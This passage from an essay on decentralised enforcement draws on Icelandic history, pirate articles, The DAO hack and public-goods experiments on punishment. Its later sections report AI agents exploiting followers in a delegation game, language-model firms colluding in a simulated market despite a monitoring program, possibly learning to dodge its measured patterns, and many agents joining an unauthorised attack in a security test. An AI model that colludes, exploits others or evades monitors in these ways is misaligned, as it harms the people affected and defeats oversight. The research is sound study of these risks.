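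Crews often lasted only months or a few years, but the practice of sailing under articles outlived any one ship. It faded when governments hunted the pirates down, and by about 1730 the great age of piracy was over. According to *An-arrgh-chy! What Blackbeard can teach us about politics* (2008), modern pirates mostly live on land and join together only briefly, so they don't need the same kind of organisation.

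### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund intended to run without any officers. It was a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of who owns what, so its rules were almost built into the system it ran on. Investors agreed that the code would override any description of it.

The fund raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Fortune's *Blockchain VC fund hacked* (2016). An investor could leave by calling a function named "split", which moved his share into a separate "child" fund. On 17 June an attacker used it to collect the same money many times. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares the flaw to a cash machine that pays out before it updates the customer's balance, so a thief can withdraw the same money repeatedly. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, which was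 roughly a third of the fund and then worth between $50 million and $60 million. According to WithSecure (2016), the developers already knew about the flaw, and one of them had publicly assured investors that The DAO was not at risk.

Anyone could see the transfers, but the code contained no rule against them. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker said he had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the program. That argument was plausible under the investors' own terms. To call it theft, people had to appeal to what the fund's designers had intended.

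Friendly programmers then used the same flaw to move most of the remaining money into another fund to keep it safe for the investors. The code allowed both the rescue and the attack because they differed only in intent.

In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016), Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin announced that the stolen money was in a child fund, from which the attacker could not withdraw it for about four weeks. This delay, an accident of the rules, gave people time to argue. Many wanted to let the loss stand, on the principle that "code is law", while others wanted to change the ledger.

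On 20 July most of the network switched to a version of the ledger that moved about 12 million ether, including the rescued money, into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85 per cent of miners, whose computers add new entries to the ledger, were working on the new version. Some of those who objected kept the old version going as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether.

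The fund had lasted less than three months. People still disagree about whether the reversal was a correction or an abuse of power. It undid a result that most participants found intolerable, but the same majority could have taken money from an investor it disliked in the same way. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* traces the idea of a "social layer" to this decision. The social layer is the people who uphold the network's priorities and can override its code.

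A ledger is easy to copy, so each side could keep a version under the rule it preferred. That would be a poor solution if the ledger held minds instead of money, because a majority might free the hidden suffering minds in its version while copies of them went on suffering in the minority's version.

### Limits of the comparison

The people in these cases had roughly equal abilities. Jón Loftsson needed other men to fight for him, and any pirate captain was vulnerable to his crew while he slept. The cases are therefore most informative about societies in which no single mind can defeat a coalition of the others.

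Icelanders and Maghribi agents also could not copy themselves. A boycott works because a cheat keeps his name and face, but a digital mind could send a duplicate to trade under a new name. The DAO's anonymous attacker came closest to having this advantage. The network took back the money on its main ledger but did not punish him.

None of these people could have destroyed everyone, either. Iceland's civil war left plenty of survivors to make peace with Norway, and The DAO's investors lost only money and could learn from their mistake. Outsiders also played a large part in how these systems worked or ended. A society that included every superhuman mind would have no outside power, such as a neighbouring king or a foreign navy, to settle its wars or stop its enforcers if they began preying on others.

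The surviving records are also selective. Saga writers took most interest in the larger farmers, and the Geniza letters come from one synagogue's storeroom. The text of Roberts's articles is incomplete because his crew threw the signed original overboard. *A General History of the Pyrates* suggests that the missing part was too horrible to show to anyone who had not joined them. Groups that fell apart within a year probably left few records, which makes these systems look more durable than they were. The DAO has the opposite bias, because it is famous for failing. We cannot tell from four such cases how often enforcement without a central authority breaks down.

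## Laboratory experiments on who should punish

Researchers can give small groups a shared task and vary who may punish, which is impossible with a historical society such as medieval Iceland, which had no king. Most experiments on punishment use the public goods game, in which a group does best if everyone contributes but each member does better by not contributing.

### The public goods game

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) gave each of four players 20 tokens, worth real money. Each player decided how many to keep and how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including the one who contributed it. If all four contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each earns 20. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, the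 free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. Compared with full contribution by all four, free riding gains that player 12 tokens and costs each of the others 8.

In the version with punishment, players see what each of the others contributed and can assign deduction points. Each point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target. Four points cancel the free rider's 12-token gain, and a fifth makes free riding worse than contributing. But each point destroys four tokens, while each contributed token creates a net gain of only 0.6 for the group. The group therefore recovers the loss from a point only after that point has led to nearly seven more tokens of contributions.

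Sigmund (2007) describes an experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which groups played six rounds without punishment and six with it. Contributions fell in the rounds without punishment and rose quickly in the rounds with it, by Sigmund's account to almost 100 per cent. They rose even when the experimenters formed new groups every round and players knew they would never meet anyone twice.

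A player in these changing groups gains nothing by punishing, because any later contributions from the culprit go to strangers. If all the players cared only about their own earnings, nobody would punish, and so nobody would contribute. The result depends on people who will pay to hurt a cheat. That willingness died out among the agents in Axelrod's simulation until he added a metanorm.

### Choosing to live with punishment

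In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to avoid punishment. In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants in seven groups of twelve chose between a community without sanctions and one where members could pay to punish or reward each other. The share choosing sanctions rose from 37 per cent in the first round to 93 per cent in the last. By then, members of the community with sanctions were contributing 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the community without them. The researchers called the community with sanctions "the undisputed winner" in their abstract (quoted in Giberson 2006).

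Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). They decided in advance to count a result as a success if, by the last round, a large majority chose sanctions and those people contributed more and earned more than the others. Five laboratories met all these conditions. In Oxford only 64 per cent of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw those who chose sanctions did not earn significantly more than the others. The clearest success was in Zurich, where 97 per cent chose sanctions and earned 50.1 tokens out of a possible 52.

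Before the fifth round, punishment cost more than it brought in, so the community with sanctions earned less than the one without in every laboratory. After that, it was clearly ahead everywhere except Valencia, where this took until after the tenth round. Only 16 to 30 per cent of high contributors punished anyone.

Free riders also had a reason to move. Once the cooperators had left the community without sanctions, the free riders who stayed had nobody to exploit and earned little more than they would have earned alone. The same incentive would apply to superhuman minds that need one another's cooperation, but not to the owner of the hidden suffering minds, who doesn't need the cooperation of others.

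### Punishing the generous

Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against applying their result to places with different cultural traditions. Herrmann and colleagues had already found large differences between places when they ran their game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Each group of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Players were anonymous and never learned who had punished them.

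Students in all the cities punished free riders to a broadly similar degree. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.7 tokens on punishing someone who had given at least 11 tokens less than they had. If all three of the others did this, the free rider would lose about 25 tokens, twice what he could gain by free riding. But in some cities players also punished people who had given as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and common in Muscat. Players could see exactly what everyone had given, so this was an abuse of the power to punish, not an error.

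Groups cooperated less where antisocial punishment was more common. When punishment was allowed, students in the least cooperative city contributed an average of 29 per cent of their endowment, while those in the most cooperative city contributed 90 per cent, or 3.1 times as much. Without punishment, the most cooperative students gave 2.3 times as much as the least cooperative. Punishment therefore widened the gap between societies, and in some of them it did not raise cooperation.

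Revenge explains part of this. Players who had lost more tokens to punishment in one round punished generous players more in the next. They could not know who had punished them, but the high contributors were the most likely suspects. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. However, sixteen groups of students are a small sample for explaining differences between countries, and a weak rule of law might be a result of antisocial punishment as well as a cause.

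A mind without vengeful feelings would have one less motive to retaliate, but it could still retaliate as a strategy to deter punishment. If a free rider answers every deduction point with one of his own, the punisher loses four tokens per point instead of one, and punishers who expect this may give up. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) list counter-punishment among the reasons that punishment by peers fails, along with punishment that is too weak.

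### Buying off the punisher

A free rider who faces a single punisher can offer a bribe instead of contributing. Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues (2017), in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, studied a public goods game in which players could offer bribes to a leader who had the power to punish them. Allowing bribes cut contributions to the public good by 25 per cent. Giving a central punisher more power usually raises contributions, but in this game it lowered them.

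The four-player game shows why bribery works. Suppose only one of the four can punish, and he would take more than 12 tokens from a free rider. A player who keeps his tokens gains 12, and the punisher loses the 8 he would have received from the project. Any bribe between 8 and 12 leaves both of them better off, while the other two lose 8 each. If all three of the others could punish, bribery would not be worthwhile, because the free rider would have to pay them at least 8 each, or 24 in total, to gain 12.

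Spreading the power to punish gives less protection in a larger group. If twelve players share 1.6 tokens for every token contributed, a free rider gains about 17 tokens while each of the others loses less than 3, so he could profitably buy off six of the other eleven. This also assumes that the punisher is harmed by the offence. An inspector who finds suffering minds on a private computer loses nothing by keeping quiet, so a small bribe might be enough.

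In a later essay, *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, Muthukrishna (2018) describes corruption as a contest between cooperation on different scales. A briber and an official cooperate with each other at the expense of a larger group. Minds that are better at cooperating may therefore also be better at corruption.

According to Nautilus, exposing leaders to public view raised contributions only when leaders had strong powers or the group stood to gain a lot from cooperating. When leaders were weak and the possible gains were poor, full transparency had no effect, and partial transparency reduced contributions below their level in the ordinary bribery game. Perhaps players who saw others offering bribes concluded that everyone did it. Muthukrishna and colleagues also found that people who had grown up in more corrupt societies were more willing to accept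 bribes, which suggests that players brought habits into the laboratory. Designed minds would have different habits but would profit just as much from a bribe.

### Punishing on doubtful evidence

In many experiments, players know exactly what everyone has done. *Punishment despite Reasonable Doubt* describes one in which their information was unreliable, but they were still very willing to punish.

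Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, varied the quality of the information and the severity of the punishment. When players could see accurately what others had contributed, more severe punishment raised both contributions and average earnings, even after deducting the cost of punishing. In the noisy version, a contributor had a 10 per cent chance of appearing to have given nothing. Groups with a standard power to punish then earned significantly less than groups with none, even in the long run. Groups with a severe power earned about as much as those with none because, according to the published version (2012), the gains from extra cooperation offset the cost of punishing.

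Incentives alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a machine fines anyone who appears to have kept all 20 tokens. With perfect information, a fine of 13 tokens is enough to deter free riding, which gains a player only 12. If a tenth of contributors wrongly appear guilty, contributing saves a player only 90 per cent of the fine, or 11.7 tokens. Selfish players then keep their tokens and pay the fine in every round, which leaves them worse off than if there were no fine. A fine of 15 restores cooperation, but each contributor loses an average of 1.5 tokens a round to mistaken fines. The same condition, that contributing must save a player more than free riding gains, set the minimum size of a bond, and it would apply to any mind that weighs gains against losses.

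With the higher fine, each player would keep 30.5 of a possible 32 tokens. The people in the experiment gained much less from severe punishment, even though the noise was similar. The rules of the two games differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the loss came from how people punished, not from the noise. An enforcer could also do better by waiting for a second report in a row before punishing. The probability of two false reports in a row about the same contributor is only 1 per cent, although a real free rider would go unpunished for an extra round.

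Missed violations weaken deterrence. Sousa (2010) tested a game in which punishments might not take effect, and found that they could not sustain cooperation when enforcement was unlikely. Sousa concludes that people must see punishment used before they will fear it. They would rarely see it used against crimes as well hidden as the suffering minds.

Better information may help more than heavier penalties. Nicklisch let players pay to learn what others had actually contributed. Most paid when the price was modest, but hardly anyone bought a cheaper partial check. Players seldom punished on imperfect information. Most of those who paid for accurate information then punished free riders, and their groups became significantly more efficient.

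### One punisher or many

Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, compared a central punisher with punishment by peers. When information was perfect or extremely noisy, the two arrangements led to similar behaviour overall. At an intermediate level of noise, punishment among peers escalated, which kept cooperation going for longer but cost so much that it badly reduced efficiency. Central punishers punished cooperators less often than peers did, which prevented many wrongful sanctions but did not increase contributions.

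Other experiments also support letting fewer people decide whom to punish. In one by Fehr, antisocial punishment disappeared almost completely when judges made that decision. *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* describes an experiment with 136 students at the University of Kent. It suggests that in small groups a single punisher may even do better than many, because money is not wasted on several people punishing the same offence.

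Voting can bring similar benefits without a ruler. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, Ambrus and Greiner (2015) let group members decide by majority vote whether to punish somebody. These groups cooperated more and earned more than groups in which each member punished alone, whether or not they could see contributions accurately. The main reason was that voting curbed antisocial punishment. A vengeful player had to persuade others who had no quarrel with the target. This result agrees with the committee model of Sah and Stiglitz, and it should hold for superhuman minds unless most of them share the same grudge or flaw.

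People may still prefer one system of punishment to another. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, let players move between groups with different systems and varied how well they could observe one another's contributions. Under perfect information, central punishment did no better than punishment by peers. The popularity of central punishment depended on the combination of how well players could observe contributions and whether the authority avoided punishing cooperators.

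The case for delegating punishment to a superhuman arbiter is strongest when ordinary members cannot see into each other's computers, but then they would also find it hard to tell whether the people it punished were guilty. Players in the laboratory at least know whether they themselves contributed, so they can tell when they are punished wrongly. A superhuman society could collect complaints of wrongful punishment, though guilty owners would complain too.

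How an authority came to power can also affect whether people obey it. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) ran a version of the game in Uganda. The players were 1,543 farmers from 50 existing producer cooperatives, according to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011). Some played under a monitor they had elected and others under one the researchers had chosen at random. They responded more to the authority of the elected monitor. In a related paper, *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, Grossman and Baldassarri also found that central punishment by a member of the community increased cooperation.

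The farmers may have felt they owed more to someone they had chosen. If so, the effect depends on a human attitude to authority that a designed mind might lack. But they may also have expected a person they had elected to judge more fairly than one picked at random. That reason could apply to superhuman minds, who might choose an enforcer by inspecting its code.

None of these experiments tested whether a central punisher would seize more power. A monitor in a game cannot change the rules, prevent the next election or refuse to give up the job when the session ends. The results therefore show how people use a limited power that the experimenter can always take back. They are more relevant to a constitutional arrangement that effectively limits its enforcers than to a Sysop.

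### Anger, guilt and bystanders

A society of designed minds might have no members willing to punish others when doing so leaves them worse off. Anger often makes people willing to do this. In *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, Hopfensitz and Reuben found that anger also drives offenders to retaliate against those who punish them, which makes a norm harder to enforce, and that guilt reduces this urge. They concluded that punishment deters effectively only if people also feel emotions such as guilt.

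Builders could give an enforcer a fixed disposition to punish breaches, and give every mind a disposition not to retaliate against fair punishment. Such a society might cooperate as well as the students in Boston did, without the revenge that undermined cooperation elsewhere. But a free rider would gain by building machines that retaliate, so others would have to check for the disposition not to. An owner could also build enforcers that were not inclined to punish him.

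Even people may not get angry about wrongs done to others. *Do humans really punish altruistically* reports an experiment in which victims of unfair treatment punished the person responsible but witnesses did not. The witnesses mostly felt envy of the unfair person's gain rather than moral anger. Another experiment suggested that some earlier evidence of selfless punishment came from people wrongly predicting how they would feel in an imagined situation.

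In the public goods game, every punisher who shares in the project is also a victim. A free rider costs each of the others 8 tokens, so they could be angry about their own loss. This is true even when the groups change every round. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that anyone would accept a loss to protect the hidden minds, whose suffering does not harm the neighbours.

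## Experiments with societies of AI agents

Language models can replace the students in games like these. A researcher describes the situation in words, the model replies with an action, and a program calculates what each player earns. The researcher can also replay any moment of the game with a different model in the same position.

### Followers who can leave

In Friedman's market, a protection firm treats its customers well because they can leave. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies how well the threat of leaving works as an organisation grows.

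In the model, an agent either stays independent or joins a group run by another agent, called the centre. Every group pays the same fixed cost each round, regardless of size, and its members split it equally. A follower saves money by sharing the cost but loses something by giving up control. The centre can exploit any of its followers by taking a fixed sum from them.

In the simulations, the group's cost was 1 a round, the loss of control was 0.6 and the amount taken by exploitation was 0.4. An independent agent's total cost is therefore 1. A follower's total is 1.1 in a group of two, which is worse, but about 0.93 in a group of three. An exploited follower's total is always more than 1, so that follower would do better alone.

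Membership is fixed for five rounds at a time, and the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round. A centre that exploits one follower for five rounds gains 1.96 on average. If the follower then leaves for good, the centre has to cover a larger share of the group's cost for the rest of the game. In a group of seven, the centre loses about 2.26 on average as a result, which is more than it gained. In a group of eight the loss is 1.70, which is less than the gain, and in a group of thirty it is 0.11.

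More generally, let κ be the group's cost, *d* the sum taken from an exploited follower, δ the chance that the game continues after a round, *L* the number of rounds before anyone can leave, and α the chance that an exploited follower finds out and leaves. The centre of a group of *m* members has no reason to exploit anyone when

αδ^*L* κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)) ≥ *d*(1 − δ^*L*).

With the values used in the simulations, groups of three to seven agents are large enough to attract followers and small enough that the threat of followers leaving restrains the centre. Dividing all thirty agents into such groups requires five to ten centres.

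The upper limit on safe group size depends heavily on how soon followers can leave. If they could leave after every round, groups of up to 16 would be safe, but if they had to wait twenty rounds, the limit would be three. Poor detection also lowers the limit, which would be four if an exploited follower had only a one-in-four chance of finding out and leaving.

### What thirty agents did

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran the game with 30 copies of GPT-6 Luna, a small language model. They instructed each agent to maximise its own total payoff and used the neutral phrase "alternative treatment" for exploitation. Each run lasted twenty periods of five rounds each.

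There were five pairs of runs, and both runs in a pair used the same random draws. In one run, a randomly chosen agent began as the centre of a single group of all thirty. In the other, every agent began alone. After each period, the program removed exploited followers from their groups. Centres then decided whether to carry on, the remaining followers decided whether to stay, and free agents could volunteer to lead or pick a group. An agent that had left a centre could usually return to it after a while.

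Several centres emerged in all ten runs, but no arrangement lasted. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a period polycentric (having several centres) if at least two groups have three to seven members. Of the 200 periods, 117 were polycentric, 55 in the runs that began with a single centre and 62 in the others. One run stayed polycentric for ten periods in a row. In other runs, groups grew to as many as 14 members, exploited their members, lost them and then formed again.

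Having several centres to choose from did not protect the followers. After the first period, centres were exploiting 52.9 per cent of followers at any given time in the runs that began with one centre, and 42.2 per cent in the runs that began with none. With only five pairs, that difference could be partly chance. The groups saved money overall compared with everyone living alone, but the centres took 91.9 per cent of the gain in the runs that began with no centre and 104.4 per cent in the runs that began with one. In the latter runs, the followers as a whole would therefore have done better without groups.

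The model predicts that small groups will restrain their centres, but only if nobody replaces a follower who leaves. In the simulations, new followers arrived and old ones came back, and some centres wrote that they were counting on this. Friedman's argument has the same weakness, because losing a customer hurts a firm only until it finds another. Reputation might have helped, but Luna agents could see only who belonged to which group, not how a centre had treated other followers, so nobody could warn newcomers as the Maghribi traders warned one another.

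Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the decisions that Luna had faced, with the same history and options. Both models volunteered to lead almost every time, but Sol chose to exploit at least one more follower in 41.8 per cent of 1,988 decisions, compared with 31.8 per cent for Luna. Even in groups of three to seven, Sol did so in 31.5 per cent of decisions and Luna in 20.8 per cent.

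In 440 decisions, Sol began exploiting someone and Luna did not. Luna's written explanations focused on the higher costs it would face once followers left, while Sol's focused on the chance of replacing them. Followers could in fact be replaced, so Sol may simply have judged the game better, though a model's explanation may not reveal the real cause of its choice. Sol's answers had no effect on the game, so nobody knows what a society of Sols would have looked like. The results don't support the hope that more capable agents exploit others less, though two models are too few to show that they exploit others more.

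### Stated rules and enforced rules

Nothing in that game prohibited exploitation. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that behave well alone can start colluding when they interact, so training them individually is not enough. It proposes a public "governance graph", which lists every status an agent can have, the evidence that moves it from one to another, and the penalties attached.

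*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, tested the idea in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much to make of two goods. They could not talk to each other, but each could see what the other had produced. Both could charge more if each concentrated on one good and left the other to its rival.

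The firms played 90 runs under each of three conditions. In the first, the instructions did not mention collusion. In the second, they included an unenforced rule against it. In the third, a program monitored the market for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating each good. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profits, and as a last resort it could suspend a firm from the market. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced their penalties.

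Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without a rule, 44.4 per cent with the written rule alone and 5.6 per cent with sanctions. The written rule alone was weak and unreliable. On a scale from 0 to 4, it lowered the average level of collusion between two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.2 to 2.4, but raised it between two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.9 to 3.6. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings of models.

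The threat of punishment was rarely enough by itself, since the program took action in 81 of 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. Its designers preferred missing some violations to punishing innocent firms, and it refused 244 requests to suspend a firm, because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. The program judged firms only by their output, so a firm that specialised for an honest reason might still look guilty.

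It is also unclear how much the sanctions achieved. The program punished mostly the same market patterns that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues later used to measure collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those patterns rather than to stop colluding. Total profits were 16 per cent lower with sanctions than without any rule, which suggests that collusion became less rewarding, but some of the difference came from the fines themselves. The firms under sanctions also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it. These notices may have helped, and the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the fines.

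Even so, the result is a warning for any society that relies on telling its members what is forbidden. It is much less informative about abuse of power, because the enforcer was a single program with published rules, and the firms could not bribe or attack it. The enforcer also had full information about what every firm produced, whereas an owner who keeps suffering minds on a private computer would not publish what the computer runs.

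### AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes dividing powers among agents, software and humans. Agents would debate and vote on the rules for each task. The system would publish those rules as smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a shared public ledger. Software would carry out the work under those contracts, and humans would judge misconduct.

Each agent would have a registered human owner, who would put down a deposit and could lose part of it if the agent misbehaved. A panel of at least five people could freeze agents, punish owners and amend the constitution. Agents could write rules about the work but not about how the system evaluates them, so a majority of agents could not vote to abolish their own penalties.

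Ruan and Zhang planned to compare the full system with three weaker versions in an economy of 200 agents over 200 rounds. Halfway through, 15 hostile agents would join, including five that voted as a bloc, and 20 agents with high reputations would disappear. Further runs would include up to 1,000 agents.

In the April 2026 version of the paper, those experiments were still in progress, and Ruan and Zhang described all their claims as hypotheses. They had completed only pilot studies with five agents and imitation contracts. The pilots showed that the game creates a conflict between private and common interests and that different rules lead to measurably different results. The pilots did not show that dividing powers prevents abuse or error.

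The planned experiment would not fully test the design either. A program with fixed rules would stand in for the human judges, so the experiment could not show whether real judges would be careless or corrupt. The experiment would also assume that four official agents, which register members, run debates, inspect the process and turn votes into contracts, are honest. Ruan and Zhang accept that the system would have no defence if both the judges and most of the agents went bad together.

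The contracts would show who is doing which task and on what terms, but not everything that happens inside the software. An owner could therefore deliver correct results produced by suffering minds. Existing networks of agents have far less protection than these contracts would provide. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) found almost no active governance in public documents about one such network, OpenClaw.

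### Do different models make different mistakes?

Dividing enforcement among several minds gives little protection if they all make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured how often existing language models share mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In a comparison of 71 models, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

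The same problem affects newer models that act as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A correlation of 0 would mean the errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean they always coincided.

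When the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The three models were therefore worth about 1.4 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1.8. The formula does not measure the accuracy of a vote, but voting also helped little. A majority of the three was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the average model. A majority of three independent judges, each 92 per cent accurate, would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

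In the earlier example of five enforcers, a tenth of each one's errors had a common cause. With a correlation of 0.56, more than half would. If each enforcer erred in 1 per cent of cases, a majority of the five would then err together in about 0.6 per cent, hardly better than a single enforcer.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3 per cent of questions in each of two sets. No voting rule could have picked the right answer to those questions. The average correlation between pairs would have predicted about 0.1 per cent in one set and 0.5 per cent in the other.

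On questions of law, a majority can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but nobody could have known which model to believe without already knowing the answers.

People may make more independent errors than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. These models are no longer the newest, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy suggests that progress may not reduce the correlation.

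Some models do make mistakes independently of one another. Over 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, although eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and much weaker ones. Combining leading and weaker models therefore adds independent judgment, but also members that are wrong more often. The mixed group voted more accurately than the three leading models on one set of questions and less accurately on another.

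Buying enforcers from different companies would not be enough to make them independent. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, the average correlation between models was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from a different family than the judge it was checking shared no fewer errors with that judge than one from the same family. A society would have to test its enforcers on cases whose answers it already knew. Nobody has such a set of cases for which computations suffer, so if every enforcer wrongly believed that a certain kind of mind could not suffer, their agreement would look like confirmation.

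Agents can also join in wrongdoing instead of stopping it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in a security test had joined an unauthorised attack. Having many agents did not by itself provide a check on wrongdoing.

### Games whose rules always hold

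In both completed experiments, the agents could act only in the ways the experimenters allowed. A program divided the costs, collected the fines and released exploited followers on time. The experiments therefore show how agents respond to an enforcer that always works, but not whether they would remove it if they could.

The agents were also far short of superintelligence. Smarter firms might have colluded in ways the program did not measure, and smarter followers might have organised a boycott. All thirty agents in each run of the delegation game were copies of one model, so a habit of that model could account for some of the exploitation. They also had instructions to maximise their own payoff. Agents that cared about their followers might have behaved better, though the builders of a real society could not count on everyone to make such agents.

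The stakes were points in a small economy, and every follower in the delegation game could eventually leave. The theory also covers followers who can never leave. In that case α is zero, and the centre has no reason to hold back, however large the group.
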